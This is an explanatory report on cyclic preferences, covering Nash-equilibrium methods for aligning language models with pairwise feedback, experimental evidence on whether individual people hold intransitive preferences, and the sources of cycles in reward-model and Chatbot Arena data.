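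| Win rate against the mixture | 50.0% | 37.1% | 62.9% |
| New policy | 76.3% | 10.3% | 13.4% |

C gains most because it beats A, the most common answer. Munos and colleagues prove that if the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule, the policy after T rounds is within 8/(τ²(T + 1)) of the equilibrium, measured by KL divergence. Halving the penalty τ quadruples this bound, so a developer who wants to get closer to the original game should expect to train for longer.

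The proof assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for every answer, which is impossible for a language model. In practice, Munos and colleagues draw one answer from the current policy and another from the mixture, and use the preference model to estimate how likely the first is to win. They make that answer more probable if its chance of winning, minus the penalty, is above one half. Drawing whole answers from the mixture is too hard, so they mix the two models' probabilities word by word. This gives a somewhat different distribution, and they leave the effect of the difference to future work.

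They also varied how much of the reference model went into the opponent. The opponent ranged from the policy itself to the reference model alone, which stays fixed. In their experiments on summarising text, playing against a mixture of the two worked best.

### Self-play

The game is the same from both sides, so a single policy can play both parts. Swamy and colleagues proposed this in 2024 in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to Zhou and colleagues, it is the only one of the main methods that also handles tasks with a series of decisions. A close relative for language models is self-play preference optimisation, or SPPO. It changes the probability of each answer as follows, and then rescales:

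new π(y) ∝ π(y) × e^(η × P(y over π))

This is Nash-MD without the first step. Huang and colleagues estimate the win rates using the SPPO procedure, which draws five answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. Answers that win more than half the time become more probable.

When preferences are cyclic, this update can keep the policy circling the Nash policy without ever settling there. If the policy mostly gives A, C becomes more common because it beats A. Once C is common, B starts to win and becomes more common in turn, until A wins again.

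The theory guarantees that the average of all the policies during training approaches a Nash policy. Over a full cycle, A, B and C might each get about a third of the probability, while the policy at any one moment strongly favours one of them. A developer who stopped training at the wrong moment would have a model that another policy could easily beat.

To use the average, the developer would have to keep every version of the language model from training and pick one at random for each answer. Zhou and colleagues consider this impractical for large models. The difficulty also arises outside language models. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) explains that most classical results about self-play concern the average, and that under a large class of standard methods the final policy fails to converge.

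### Making the final policy converge

Much of the work since then has tried to make the final policy converge quickly. In each round of EGPO, Zhou and colleagues make a trial update to the policy and work out how often each answer would win against the trial policy. They then go back to the policy they had at the start of the round and use those win rates to make the real update.

In the cycle, a policy that mostly gives A takes a trial step towards C. B does better against the trial policy than against the original, so the real step turns slightly towards B. This earlier turn makes the policy spiral inwards instead of circling. In the game with the penalty, Zhou and colleagues prove that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor each round. If the estimated win rates contain random errors, the policy still converges at the same rate, but only to within a distance that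 depends on the size of the errors.

EGPO also matches its theory more closely in practice. Many earlier methods define each new policy as the solution of a separate optimisation problem. Developers can take only a few steps towards solving each problem, so errors build up from round to round. EGPO computes each new policy with just a gradient step.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the penalty because it leads to the equilibrium of a different game. The paper uses an older method called optimistic multiplicative weights, which treats the last round's win rates as a forecast of the next round's. In one simulation, three answers formed a cycle in which each always beat the next, and the policy began by almost always giving the first. The policy swung back and forth for a while, then approached the Nash policy,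 with the distance shrinking by a roughly constant factor each round.

Their theorem requires that some Nash policy gives every possible answer a positive probability. This is a strong condition, because every answer must then win exactly half the time against that policy. It fails if one possible answer is gibberish that loses to all the others, or if one answer beats all the others. So the theorem suits a shortlist of closely matched answers better than the full set of answers a language model could write. Chen and colleagues also mention an earlier result that convergence can be arbitrarily slow for a broad class of methods that includes theirs, even when each player has only two options.

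The table compares what these researchers have proved. The last column gives the approximate number of rounds needed to come within ε of a Nash policy in the game without the penalty, omitting constants and some smaller factors.

| Method | What converges | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (Swamy and colleagues; SPPO) | Average policy | 1/ε² |
| Nash-MD | Final policy, in the game with the penalty | No result |
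| EGPO | Final policy | 1/ε |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Final policy, if the condition above holds | log(1/ε) |

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* gives a more general procedure, which modifies a method whose average policy converges so that its final policy converges. With optimistic multiplicative weights, the error after T rounds is proportional to 1/T and grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

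Some of the newer methods aim at the final policy, but Huang and colleagues change the preferences during training. Their method starts with the ranking part and gradually adds the cyclic part, on the theory that a model should learn what makes answers good in general before it learns finer points of style. With their preferred setting, they multiply the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t in round t, so the cyclic part has no weight in the first round.

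They prove that the average policy approaches a Nash policy of the full game as the number of rounds grows, but their experiments last only three rounds. In the third round, the ranking part still has a weight of 1.58 and the cyclic part only 0.42. Starting with extra weight on the cyclic part worked less well, so the benefits they report may come more from the ranking than from the cycles.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same game to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The current model competes against its previous version, and a penalty keeps it near the original model. Estimating win rates for images takes a lot of resources, so the training loss uses only which image in each pair won.

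### Why the designers drop the score

The main reason is that pooled feedback can be cyclic even if each person's preferences are not. Munos and colleagues give an example with the same structure as Condorcet's three voters.

This argument does not require any individual to have cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues describe whether individuals have them as a long-standing research question, and Zhou and colleagues allow that individuals' preferences may well be transitive. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 experiment as evidence that human preferences can be cyclic, but the experiment is weaker evidence than they suggest, given the later reanalyses.

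A second reason is that people disagree. Munos and colleagues imagine three types of people, in almost equal numbers, whose pooled preferences form a cycle. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, a reward model gives one answer a slightly higher score, and a system trained to maximise the score always gives that answer. If the same type becomes slightly more common, the system always gives a different answer. The Nash policy gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases, which Munos and colleagues think better reflects the diversity of people's preferences.

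They also show that maximising a score can conflict with winning comparisons even when there is no cycle and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Suppose people prefer Y to X 90% of the time, Y to Z 82% of the time and Z to X 67% of the time. The scores are then 0 for X, 2.20 for Y and 0.69 for Z. With no restrictions, Y is best by either standard. But suppose the policy must give X twice as often as Y, as a strong penalty for leaving the reference model might require. Giving X two-thirds of the time and Y one-third has an average score of 0.73, slightly better than the 0.69 from always giving Z. Yet Z wins against that mixture 50.5% of the time, a very narrow majority.

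Another problem is that the scores depend on which comparisons are in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, changing how often each answer appears can change the best-fitting scores. For example, suppose the data consists of pairs drawn at random from a large pool of offers in which the three jobs are equally common. If a comparison between identical offers counts as half a win, A wins 60% of the time, C 47% and B 43%. The best-fitting scores put the jobs in the same order as these win rates, so the reward model ranks A first.

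Now suppose 10% of the offers are B, and A and C make up 45% each. C then wins 52.5% of the time and A 49.5%, because A has fewer chances to beat B. The reward model now ranks C first, although the person's preferences have not changed. A general preference model with enough data on every pair would learn the same choice probabilities from either pool.

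## Whether individual cycles remain once noise is allowed for

A general preference model would learn the cycle among the three jobs from the person's answers. That helps the person only if the cycle reflects their preferences rather than mistakes in their answers. In reanalyses of Tversky's gambles, a minority of participants made choices that shifting rankings explain poorly. Since 2018, researchers have looked for stronger evidence, using gambles designed to produce more cycles and methods that separate preferences from mistakes.

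### Three lotteries that each beat the next

In 1959, the mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybula showed that three lotteries can each be more likely than not to beat the next. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, illustrate the paradox with investment portfolios. Suppose a broker earns a reward if their portfolio outperforms a rival's, and has these options:

| Portfolio | Three equally likely results |
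|---|---|
| A | $4m, $4m, $1m |
| B | $3m, $3m, $3m |
| C | $5m, $2m, $2m |

Each portfolio earns $3m on average. A beats B whenever A earns $4m, and B beats C whenever C earns $2m, each with a chance of 2/3. C beats A if C earns $5m (a chance of 1/3) or if C earns $2m while A earns $1m (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9), for a total chance of 5/9.

A broker who wants only to beat one rival should therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A broker who relied on transitivity would wrongly infer from the first two comparisons that A is better than C, and would then lose five times in nine.

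The cycle disappears if all three portfolios compete at once. A then has a 4/9 chance of coming first, C has 3/9 and B has 2/9, so the broker should choose A, even though C usually beats A when only those two compete.

Few people choose a lottery just because it is likely to pay more than another. But Butler and Pogrebna suspected that lotteries with this structure might produce cycles for other reasons too.

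### Butler and Pogrebna's experiment

They built ten sets of three lotteries that resembled the paradox, plus a control set. Each lottery had three equally likely prizes. One set was:

| Lottery | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

One hundred students at the University of Warwick chose one lottery from every pair in each set. They then ranked the three lotteries in each set, did an unrelated task, and repeated all the choices and rankings. Finally, each student played one randomly selected choice for real money.

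Someone who always picks the option more likely to win would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. We can call this the winner cycle. Researchers sometimes call the opposite choices a regret cycle, because regret theory can explain them. The person takes Y, the safe £10, over X, but takes Z over Y for fear of missing £27, and takes X over Z.

In this set, 59 students gave a cycle the first time and 60 the second, compared with eight and then four in the control set. Across the ten experimental sets, the average rate of cycles was 26.5%, close to the 25% that tossing coins would produce. The average alone is therefore weak evidence that the cycles are more than noise, but the detailed results are more convincing.

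The 60% in the set above is too high to come from shifting rankings, which produce a cycle in at most a third of rounds even if people draw a fresh ranking for every choice.

Students also repeated their cycles. With 100 students and ten sets, there were 1,000 chances for a student to give the same three answers both times. This happened 366 times, and 117 of those repeated patterns were cycles. Random answers would have produced about 125 repeated patterns, including about 31 cycles. The 51 students who changed their answers least averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, against 4.6 for the rest. If cycles were mostly mistakes, one would expect the more careful students to have fewer.

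When students ranked all three lotteries, their answers gave another reason to doubt that they had stable rankings to report. Anyone who ranks Y, the safe £10, first must at that moment prefer it to Z. So under any mixture of rankings, students could not rank Y first more often than they chose it over Z. But they ranked Y first in 97 of 200 cases and chose it over Z in only 71 of 200. Adding X to the menu made Y more attractive compared with Z.

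The mixture could still be correct if people hold different rankings when they see three lotteries than when they see two. An AI system would then need to decide which kind of question reveals what the person wants.

### Estimating mistakes from repeated answers

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, estimated how many students really had cyclic preferences. His model assumes that each person has one true preference in each pair throughout the session but sometimes chooses the other option by mistake. These true preferences can form a ranking or a cycle.

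Suppose the chance of a mistake in a certain pair is e. A person contradicts themselves if they make a mistake on one occasion but not the other, so:

chance of contradictory answers = 2e(1 − e)

If 18% of people contradict themselves, e is 10%. This estimate does not assume that anyone's preferences are transitive.

If the error rate is 10% for every pair, a person with a true cycle repeats it on both rounds only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), because all six answers have to match their true preferences. Someone with a true ranking has a less than 1% chance of producing a repeated cycle, because they would have to make one particular mistake twice and no others. Counting repeated cycles therefore misses many people with cyclic preferences and wrongly includes few people with rankings.

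Birnbaum estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of students had a true regret cycle in the three sets with the strongest evidence. The average estimate across all eleven sets was 18%, higher than in earlier studies with similar tasks. There was much less evidence of winner cycles, so the paradox that inspired the experiment doesn't explain most of the cycles found.

The 51% comes from the set with the £27 prize, where the model fits badly. The model implies that a further 37% of students had a winner cycle in this set, although nobody gave that cycle both times. The answers also changed between the rounds in a way the model does not allow. Of the 59 students who gave the regret cycle at first, 33 did not repeat it, while only 13 others switched to it. Everyone had to rank the lotteries between the rounds, which may have changed some students' minds. The model fits the other two sets well, so their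 estimates of 34% and 38% are more reliable.

In *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, Butler (2020) accepts the main result and agrees that the evidence is better for regret cycles. He explains that he and Pogrebna had not been sure which direction to expect. The paradox itself suggested cycles in the opposite direction, but they had made the riskier lotteries worth more on average, which could push people towards regret cycles.

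### Asking the same people sixty times

Two rounds of answers can show that some members of a group have cyclic preferences, but not how often any one person has them. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) therefore tested 24 American students over 30 short sessions, using the four sets that had produced the most cycles. Each pair appeared twice per session, or 60 times in all. Birnbaum left out two students who answered almost at random.

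Seven of the other 22 had statistically significant cycles at least part of the time. They differed a great deal:

- One student had a winner cycle in all four sets almost throughout. Birnbaum estimates that it was this student's true pattern 95% of the time.
- Another gave a winner cycle on 110 of 120 occasions in two of the sets, and the same ranking on 113 of 120 occasions in the other two.
- A third gave mixed answers for 21 sessions and then changed to the winner cycle. In the last eight sessions, this student gave it every time in every set.

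The third student's choices are a real example of cycles that the triangle inequality does not detect. This student had eight sessions of perfectly repeated cycles, yet over all 30 sessions the three proportions in each set add up to between 1.5 and 1.8, well within the limits.

However, cycles were much rarer than at Warwick. For these four sets, Birnbaum's method estimates that true cycles made up 44% of patterns in the Warwick data and 14% in the new data. In the set with the £27 prize, regret cycles fell from 51% to 2%. Most of the American students usually made choices that fit a ranking, often one that favoured the lottery with the smallest spread of prizes. The new experiment confirms that some people have stable cycles, but it doesn't confirm that any particular set of lotteries reliably produces them.

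People may also make the same mistake consistently. In each session, Birnbaum included two checks in which one gamble paid at least as much as the other whichever coloured marble came up. Five of the 22 students chose the worse gamble more than half the time. Two of them chose it every time and almost never contradicted themselves. They may have been choosing the smaller spread of prizes without noticing that the other gamble never paid less. An AI system that treated every consistent choice as a considered preference would misread these students, and it might misread a consistent cycle in the same way.

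### Quick choices and slow choices

Birnbaum's model assumes that people's true preferences stay the same within a session. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) drop that assumption in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* and use the time people take to choose. People usually decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they find the options nearly equal. They also make more mistakes in the second case, so mistakes tend to be slow.

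The researchers represent preferences with a strength-of-preference function v(x, y), which allows cycles. The strength a person feels at any moment is v(x, y) plus noise. The noise distribution can have almost any shape and can differ from pair to pair, but its average must be zero. The person chooses x if the felt strength favours x, and chooses faster the further that strength is from zero in either direction.

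The speed test looks at every possible deadline. The person passes it for x over y if, among all the choices they made before any given deadline, they chose x at least as often as y:

P(x over y) × F(x, y; t) ≥ P(y over x) × F(y, x; t), for every time t

Here F(x, y; t) is the share of the person's x choices that took less than time t. If the inequality is strict at some t, the test shows a strict preference for x. In the proof, s is the strength of preference the person feels at the moment of choice, with positive values favouring x.

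1. Choices made before a deadline t are those where s is beyond some level k in either direction. An earlier deadline means a higher k.
2. The left side of the condition is therefore the probability that s > k, and the right side is the probability that s < −k.
3. The average of s is v(x, y), and it equals the integral of P(s > k) − P(s < −k) over all k from zero upwards.
4. If x is at least level at every deadline, this difference is never negative. So v(x, y) cannot be negative either.

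Jim's adviser, who always picks the nearest meeting place, shows how the test deals with shifting rankings. On Mondays and Fridays she chooses the alumni centre over the library, and the two are next to each other in her ranking. On Wednesdays she chooses the library, which she then ranks first, over the alumni centre, which she ranks last. If she decides faster when the gap is larger, her library choices will be the fastest. By an early deadline she will therefore have chosen the library more often, so she fails the test for the alumni centre even though she chooses it two-thirds of the time overall.

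More generally, shifting rankings can make majorities form a cycle, but they can't do this to average strengths. If a person gives each option a score that shifts from moment to moment, the average gap between two options is the gap between their average scores. Those gaps always add up to zero around a loop. So if someone passes the test for every pair in a cycle, shifting scores and unbiased noise cannot explain the cycle.

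### Participant 27

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to an experiment in which 30 people chose between gambles while lying in a brain scanner. Each person chose 20 times within each pair. Participant 27's cycle involves three gambles:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| y₃ | $450 | 35% |
| y₄ | $425 | 38% |
| y₅ | $400 | 41% |

This participant chose y₅ over y₄ 65% of the time, y₄ over y₃ 90% of the time and y₃ over y₅ 60% of the time. To apply the test to the last pair, the researchers estimated how quickly the participant made the 12 choices of y₃ and the eight choices of y₅. On those estimates, y₃ had been chosen more often than y₅ by every deadline. The same was true of the majority choice in the other two pairs, so the participant passed the test on all three pairs in the cycle.

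Participant 26 had a similar cycle, with majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, but failed the test in one pair, where the option chosen less often overall was chosen more often at some deadlines. This result doesn't establish whether participant 26 had a ranking.

The claim that participant 27's cycle cannot come from noise is too strong because it leaves out sampling error. The proof concerns the person's true choice probabilities and speeds, but the researchers estimated these from 20 choices per pair, without a significance test. Someone who chose by tossing a fair coin would have about a 25% chance of choosing y₃ at least 12 times out of 20.

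### How many cycles passed

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also used an experiment in which 60 people chose between similar gambles, 12 times per pair in each of four conditions. The conditions varied the time limit and whether the chances appeared as pies or bars. The researchers looked at every loop, meaning three or more gambles that a person might prefer in a cycle. They could test a loop only if the person passed the speed test in one direction or the other for every pair in it.

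| | 60 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that passed the speed test | 56.67% | 77.00% |
| Loops that could be tested | 20.82% | 54.25% |
| Cycles among testable loops, average per person | 19.24% | 13.83% |
| Cycles among testable loops, median person | 19.69% | 9.09% |
| Lowest and highest person | 2.25% to 40.00% | 0% to 50.00% |

Most apparent cycles remain unresolved. Of the cycles in people's majority choices, 19.24% passed the test in the larger experiment and 39.58% in the smaller one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their count a lower bound, since some of the unresolved cycles may also be real. They found no significant difference between the first and second halves of the sessions, or between choices with and without a time limit, so tiredness and hurry probably don't explain the results.

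Luck could explain some of these cycles. A rough calculation, ignoring the way the researchers smooth their estimates, suggests that with 20 choices per pair, someone who tossed a coin for every choice and took a random amount of time would pass the test in one direction or the other for about 35% of pairs. All three pairs in a loop of three would pass about 4% of the time, and a quarter of those loops would be cycles. So about 1% of all loops of three would look like genuine cycles.

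In the scanner experiment, the averages imply that roughly 7% of all loops were cycles that passed, far more than this kind of luck would produce. The larger experiment had only 12 choices per pair, which raises the coin-tosser's figure to about 2%, compared with roughly 4% in the data. Sampling error could therefore account for a good part of the cycles in the larger experiment, but is unlikely to account for most of those in the scanner experiment.

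### Small steps that do not add up

Of the cycles that passed in the larger experiment, the ten most common all came from five gambles whose prizes rose in steps of only $1.27, and none came from the gambles whose prizes rose in steps of $3 to $5. In one typical cycle, the person twice gives up $1.27 of the prize for an extra 1/24 chance of winning. But when choosing directly between the first and last gambles, the person gives up the extra 2/24 chance to get the $2.54 back. This loop could be tested in 48 cases, and 28 of them were cycles in this direction.

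Participant 27 shows the same pattern, twice giving up $25 to raise the chance of winning by three percentage points, then giving up six percentage points for $50. Others in the same experiment cycled in the opposite direction, which is the pattern Tversky set out to produce. They accepted a slightly lower chance of winning for a slightly larger prize three times in a row, then chose the first gamble over the last.

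Both patterns resemble Fred's attitude to the price of lunch, where a small difference gets less weight than its size relative to a large one would suggest. Tversky proved that when options have two features, such as prize and chance, weighing differences in this way guarantees transitive preferences only if the person applies the same rule to differences in both features, apart from a change of scale.

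Models of this kind also help to explain whose preferences are transitive. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, fitted a simple one to data from Tversky's experiment and six later repetitions of it. Its two parameters determine whether it predicts that a person's choices will form a ranking or a cycle. The model fitted most people well and correctly described many whose majority choices were cyclic.

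Many of the people whose choices formed a ranking seemed to consider only one of the two features, always choosing the larger prize or always the better chance of winning. A rule that uses only one feature cannot produce a cycle. Ranyard and colleagues suggest that some people may adopt such a rule to save effort during a long series of similar choices.

People whose preferences form a ranking have not necessarily thought harder about what they want than people whose preferences form a cycle. Someone who weighs both features of the gambles and ends up with a cycle may have paid more attention than someone who looks only at the prize.

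Different models give different counts of people with cyclic preferences, even for the same participants. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention two other analyses of the scanner experiment. One found that a model allowing cycles fitted 14 of the 30 participants well, while the other found that such models best described only seven.

### From gambles to jobs

Nearly all of this evidence concerns small gambles that researchers designed to produce cycles. In the scanner experiment, 100 of the "dollars" were worth one euro, so participant 27's choice of y₃ over y₅ cost about six cents on average. Someone may reasonably decide that so small a loss isn't worth the effort of choosing consistently. Gambles that suit this purpose are also uncommon. Butler estimates that at most one in 56 sets of three lotteries of the kind he studied has the structure of the paradox.

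The evidence for cycles is thinner outside gambling. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues list reports of cycles in choices between sums of money paid at different times, and between products such as sound systems and flight plans. They describe the evidence as less robust for medical treatments and sexual partners. None of these studies shows how often people have cyclic preferences about jobs, homes or other things that matter greatly to them.

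The speed test would be easy to apply to the three jobs if someone could offer them often enough. The person chooses C over A 60% of the time, which is the least consistent of the three choices in the cycle. If they choose C more often than A at every deadline, and the other two pairs also pass, the cycle is unlikely to be noise. If they mostly choose A when they decide fastest, they may prefer A on average and choose C mainly when they find the decision hard.

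But this interpretation assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a large body of research supporting this, and distraction usually makes people slower. Choosing a job might be different, because the person may choose C quickly when its salary catches their eye, but choose A when they take the time to think about the commute and the hours. Their quick choices would then be the mistakes, and the speed test would count an impulse as their preference. The test also assumes that noise averages zero, so it cannot rule out a lasting bias towards whichever job has the most eye-catching salary.

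## Where the cycles in reward-model data come from

The gamble experiments followed individuals through many repeated choices, whereas reward models usually learn from many people, or AI systems standing in for them, each comparing a few answers. A cycle in reward-model data might come from one person's preferences, from pooling people or prompts, or from annotators who overlook what matters in an answer.

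### What each data format can show

Developers mainly collect feedback by asking annotators to choose between two answers, rank several answers, or score each answer, for example from 1 to 7.

Preference data can record a cycle only when annotators compare answers two at a time and cover enough pairs to form a loop, which takes at least three answers to the same prompt. A dataset with one pair per prompt contains no loops, so it would look the same whether or not its annotators had cyclic preferences. Rankings and scores cannot record cycles, because an annotator who fills in a ranking has to put some answer first.

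The inconsistency can return in another form, in which the order of two answers depends on a third. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 language models rank three answers, then replaced the third answer with a different one. The replacement reversed the order of the other two in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger. When the third answer came first in the prompt, the rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. Butler and Pogrebna's students also seemed to change their minds about two lotteries when a third was added to the list.

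Choosing between two answers has the opposite drawback, because it can produce a preference even when the answers are about equally good. Tripathi and colleagues gave four language models pairs of answers that followed the instructions equally well. The models gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when they scored them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when they compared them directly, although a tie was one of the options. If a judge compares three equally good answers two at a time and picks each winner at random, the choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time.

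### When scores fit exactly

The Bradley–Terry model requires the log-odds around every loop of answers to add up to zero. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that this condition is also sufficient. If comparisons connect all the answers and every loop sums to zero, there are scores that fit the choice probabilities exactly:

1. Pick any answer and give it a score of 0.
2. For each other answer, follow a chain of compared pairs back to the first answer and add up the log-odds along the way. The total is that answer's score.
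3. Two chains from the same answer could only give different totals if going along one and back along the other made a loop with a sum other than zero. There are no such loops, so the scores are consistent.

The number of independent loops to check is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of answers, plus one. A single pair has no loops (1 − 2 + 1 = 0), and four answers with all six pairs compared have three (6 − 4 + 1 = 3).

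When log-odds do not sum to zero around some loops, they split into a part that scores can fit and a cyclic part, as in the model by Huang and colleagues. Xing weights each pair by how often people compared it. The scores minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, and the cyclic part is the remainder. The weighted squares of the two parts then add up to those of the original log-odds, so the cyclic part's share of the total can be calculated. For the three jobs, with equal weights, the squares add up to 5.71 and the cyclic part accounts for 3.97, or 69%.

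Data can have a cyclic part even if nobody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because a cyclic part shows only that no scores fit exactly. Suppose someone ranks A first, B second and C third, and chooses the higher-ranked option 70% of the time in every pair. This person has no preference cycle. But their log-odds for A over C are 0.85, while scores that fit the other two pairs would give 1.69. The log-odds around the loop therefore don't sum to zero, and the cyclic part's share is 11%.

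### Votes on Chatbot Arena

In July 2026, Xing looked for a cyclic part in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. The public data contain 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing left out ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models, with 43 independent loops.

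Random variation in the votes would produce some cyclic part even if scores fitted the true probabilities perfectly. To find out how much, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was 4.2% in the real votes. Only 0.8% of simulations would be expected to reach a share that high (p = 0.008).

The result depends somewhat on which votes count:

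| Votes included | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pairs with at least 50 votes, no ties | 0.046 |
| Pairs with at least 100 votes, no ties | 0.008 |
| Pairs with at least 200 votes, no ties | 0.008 |
| Pairs with at least 100 votes, each tie counting as half a win for both models | 0.06 |

Counting ties as half wins pulls all the log-odds towards zero, which makes any cyclic part harder to detect. But a tie is also a voter's real answer, so the evidence is less clear than the main result suggests.

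The misfit is small. Xing estimates that, after allowing for random variation, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The cyclic share of 4.2% is well below the 11% for the person who chooses the higher-ranked option 70% of the time. The votes are evidence that no single set of scores fits them exactly, but they may not contain three models that beat each other in a cycle.

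Even a clear cycle would say little about individual voters, because the items are models and not answers. Suppose one person votes on three kinds of prompt:

- On coding prompts, they like model X's answers best, then Y's, then Z's.
- On creative prompts, they like Y's best, then Z's, then X's.
- On maths prompts, they like Z's best, then X's, then Y's.

If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, this person votes for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two-thirds of the time each, even though their ranking of the answers to any one prompt has no cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox with the three kinds of prompt in place of three voters. On the real site, different people also vote on different prompts, which is a second source of aggregate cycles.

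Xing also analysed some kinds of prompt separately. For coding prompts the cyclic share was 8.1%, against 4.5% expected from random variation. For creative prompts it was 4.1% against 2.9%, and for maths prompts it was no higher than expected. The coding result suggests that mixing broad kinds of prompt doesn't fully explain the cycles. However, it is based on fewer votes and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.088), and coding prompts are themselves varied.

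### Uneven attention

Xing offers an explanation that does not depend on pooling. Checking a long answer takes effort, so annotators may notice some differences between answers and miss others. The model is:

log-odds of choosing x over y = η + β × (R(x) − R(y))

R(x) is the score the annotator would give x after considering everything relevant, and β is the attention they pay to the difference between x and y. η is a pull towards one answer for other reasons, such as its position or format. The idea comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only as long as it seems worth the effort. β is lower when a difference is harder to check.

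When people split evenly between two answers, the answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way few people notice. For example, a program with a subtle security flaw might win half its comparisons with a safe one because both look tidy.

Suppose an annotator's considered scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and nothing else pulls them towards any answer. They pay different amounts of attention to each pair:

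| Choice | Considered difference | Attention | Log-odds | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

The loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no scores fit these choices exactly. The best-fitting scores even put B above A, although the annotator has a consistent ranking with A at the top.

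When only attention varies, the annotator still chooses the better answer more often than not in every pair, because β cannot be negative. Uneven attention alone can therefore give the data a cyclic part, but it cannot produce a preference cycle. To produce one, the model also needs a pull that changes from pair to pair. A constant liking for short answers would not be enough, because it only adds to the scores of short answers.

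The person choosing between jobs could be an example. Suppose their considered scores are also 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, but A's advantages over C are hard to see, so attention for that pair is only 0.2. A then leads by 0.4. If C has an eye-catching salary that adds 0.81 in its favour whenever the two appear together, C leads by 0.41, and the person chooses C 60% of the time.

This explanation is plausible, but choices alone can't confirm it. Xing proves that for any considered scores and any levels of attention, some set of pulls will reproduce the same choice probabilities, so the person's choices would fit the ranking C, B, A just as well. The model also assumes that considered preferences come from scores. It therefore shows that someone whose considered preferences form a ranking can make cyclic choices, but not that any particular person has such preferences.

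Replacing the reward model with a general preference model does not solve the problem either. It could learn the choice probabilities accurately, including the salary's influence, but would treat that influence as part of what the person prefers. Collecting more of the same data helps only with random variation, and a great deal of data is needed when attention is low. Xing calculates that halving attention roughly quadruples the minimum number of choices needed to tell which of two answers the person considers better.

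Response times might provide the missing information. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements of which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Differences in sensitivity were measurable because the experimenters knew the right answers. The most sensitive participant responded to the same difference six times as strongly as the least sensitive. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, though people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

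In that experiment, however, the difference was clearly visible. Someone who never notices the flaw in a program might decide as quickly as someone who sees that one option is clearly better, so a fast choice would not show that they had considered everything relevant.

### Finer representations and pooled cycles

A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, before scoring it. Answers with the same representation must get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more detailed representation can reveal cycles that a less detailed one hides.

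In one example, two-thirds of people's choices favour answer A over B, two-thirds favour B over C, and two-thirds favour C over A. If the reward model's representation records only one feature, which A and C share, the model treats A and C as the same answer. On average, people choose this merged answer over B half of the time, so the cycle disappears. But the model also predicts an even split between A and C, when people choose A only a third of the time. A second feature would separate all three answers, but no scores could then fit the choices exactly, because the log-odds around the loop add up to 2.08 and any set of scores would make them add up to zero.

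The reward model's avoidable error therefore has two parts: the information lost when the representation merges different answers, and the misfit that remains because each representation gets one score. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound for each. As the representation becomes more detailed, the bound on lost information falls and the one on misfit rises. The proof concerns only these bounds, so the actual number of cycles could still fall at some steps.

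Describing Fred's lunches in more detail removed his cycle, because no option then appeared in more than one comparison. In reward-model data, a more detailed representation has the opposite effect, because it creates new loops by separating answers that people compare with one another.

Dong and colleagues tested their theory on three sets of human preferences:

- Jester contains people's ratings of jokes.
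- Sushi contains people's rankings of types of sushi.
- MT-Bench contains people's choices between answers from language models.

In all three, the misfit grew as the representation became more detailed, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level.

In Jester and Sushi, each person's ratings or rankings are transitive by construction, so any cycles must come from pooling people. MT-Bench doesn't guarantee that each evaluator's choices are transitive, but it also combines the choices of many evaluators. The misfit measures more than cycles, because it can be positive even when the majority choices form a ranking.

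### Labels from AI systems

Developers often use language models instead of people to compare answers. A cycle in the resulting labels affects a reward model trained on them, even though it is not direct evidence about anyone's preferences.

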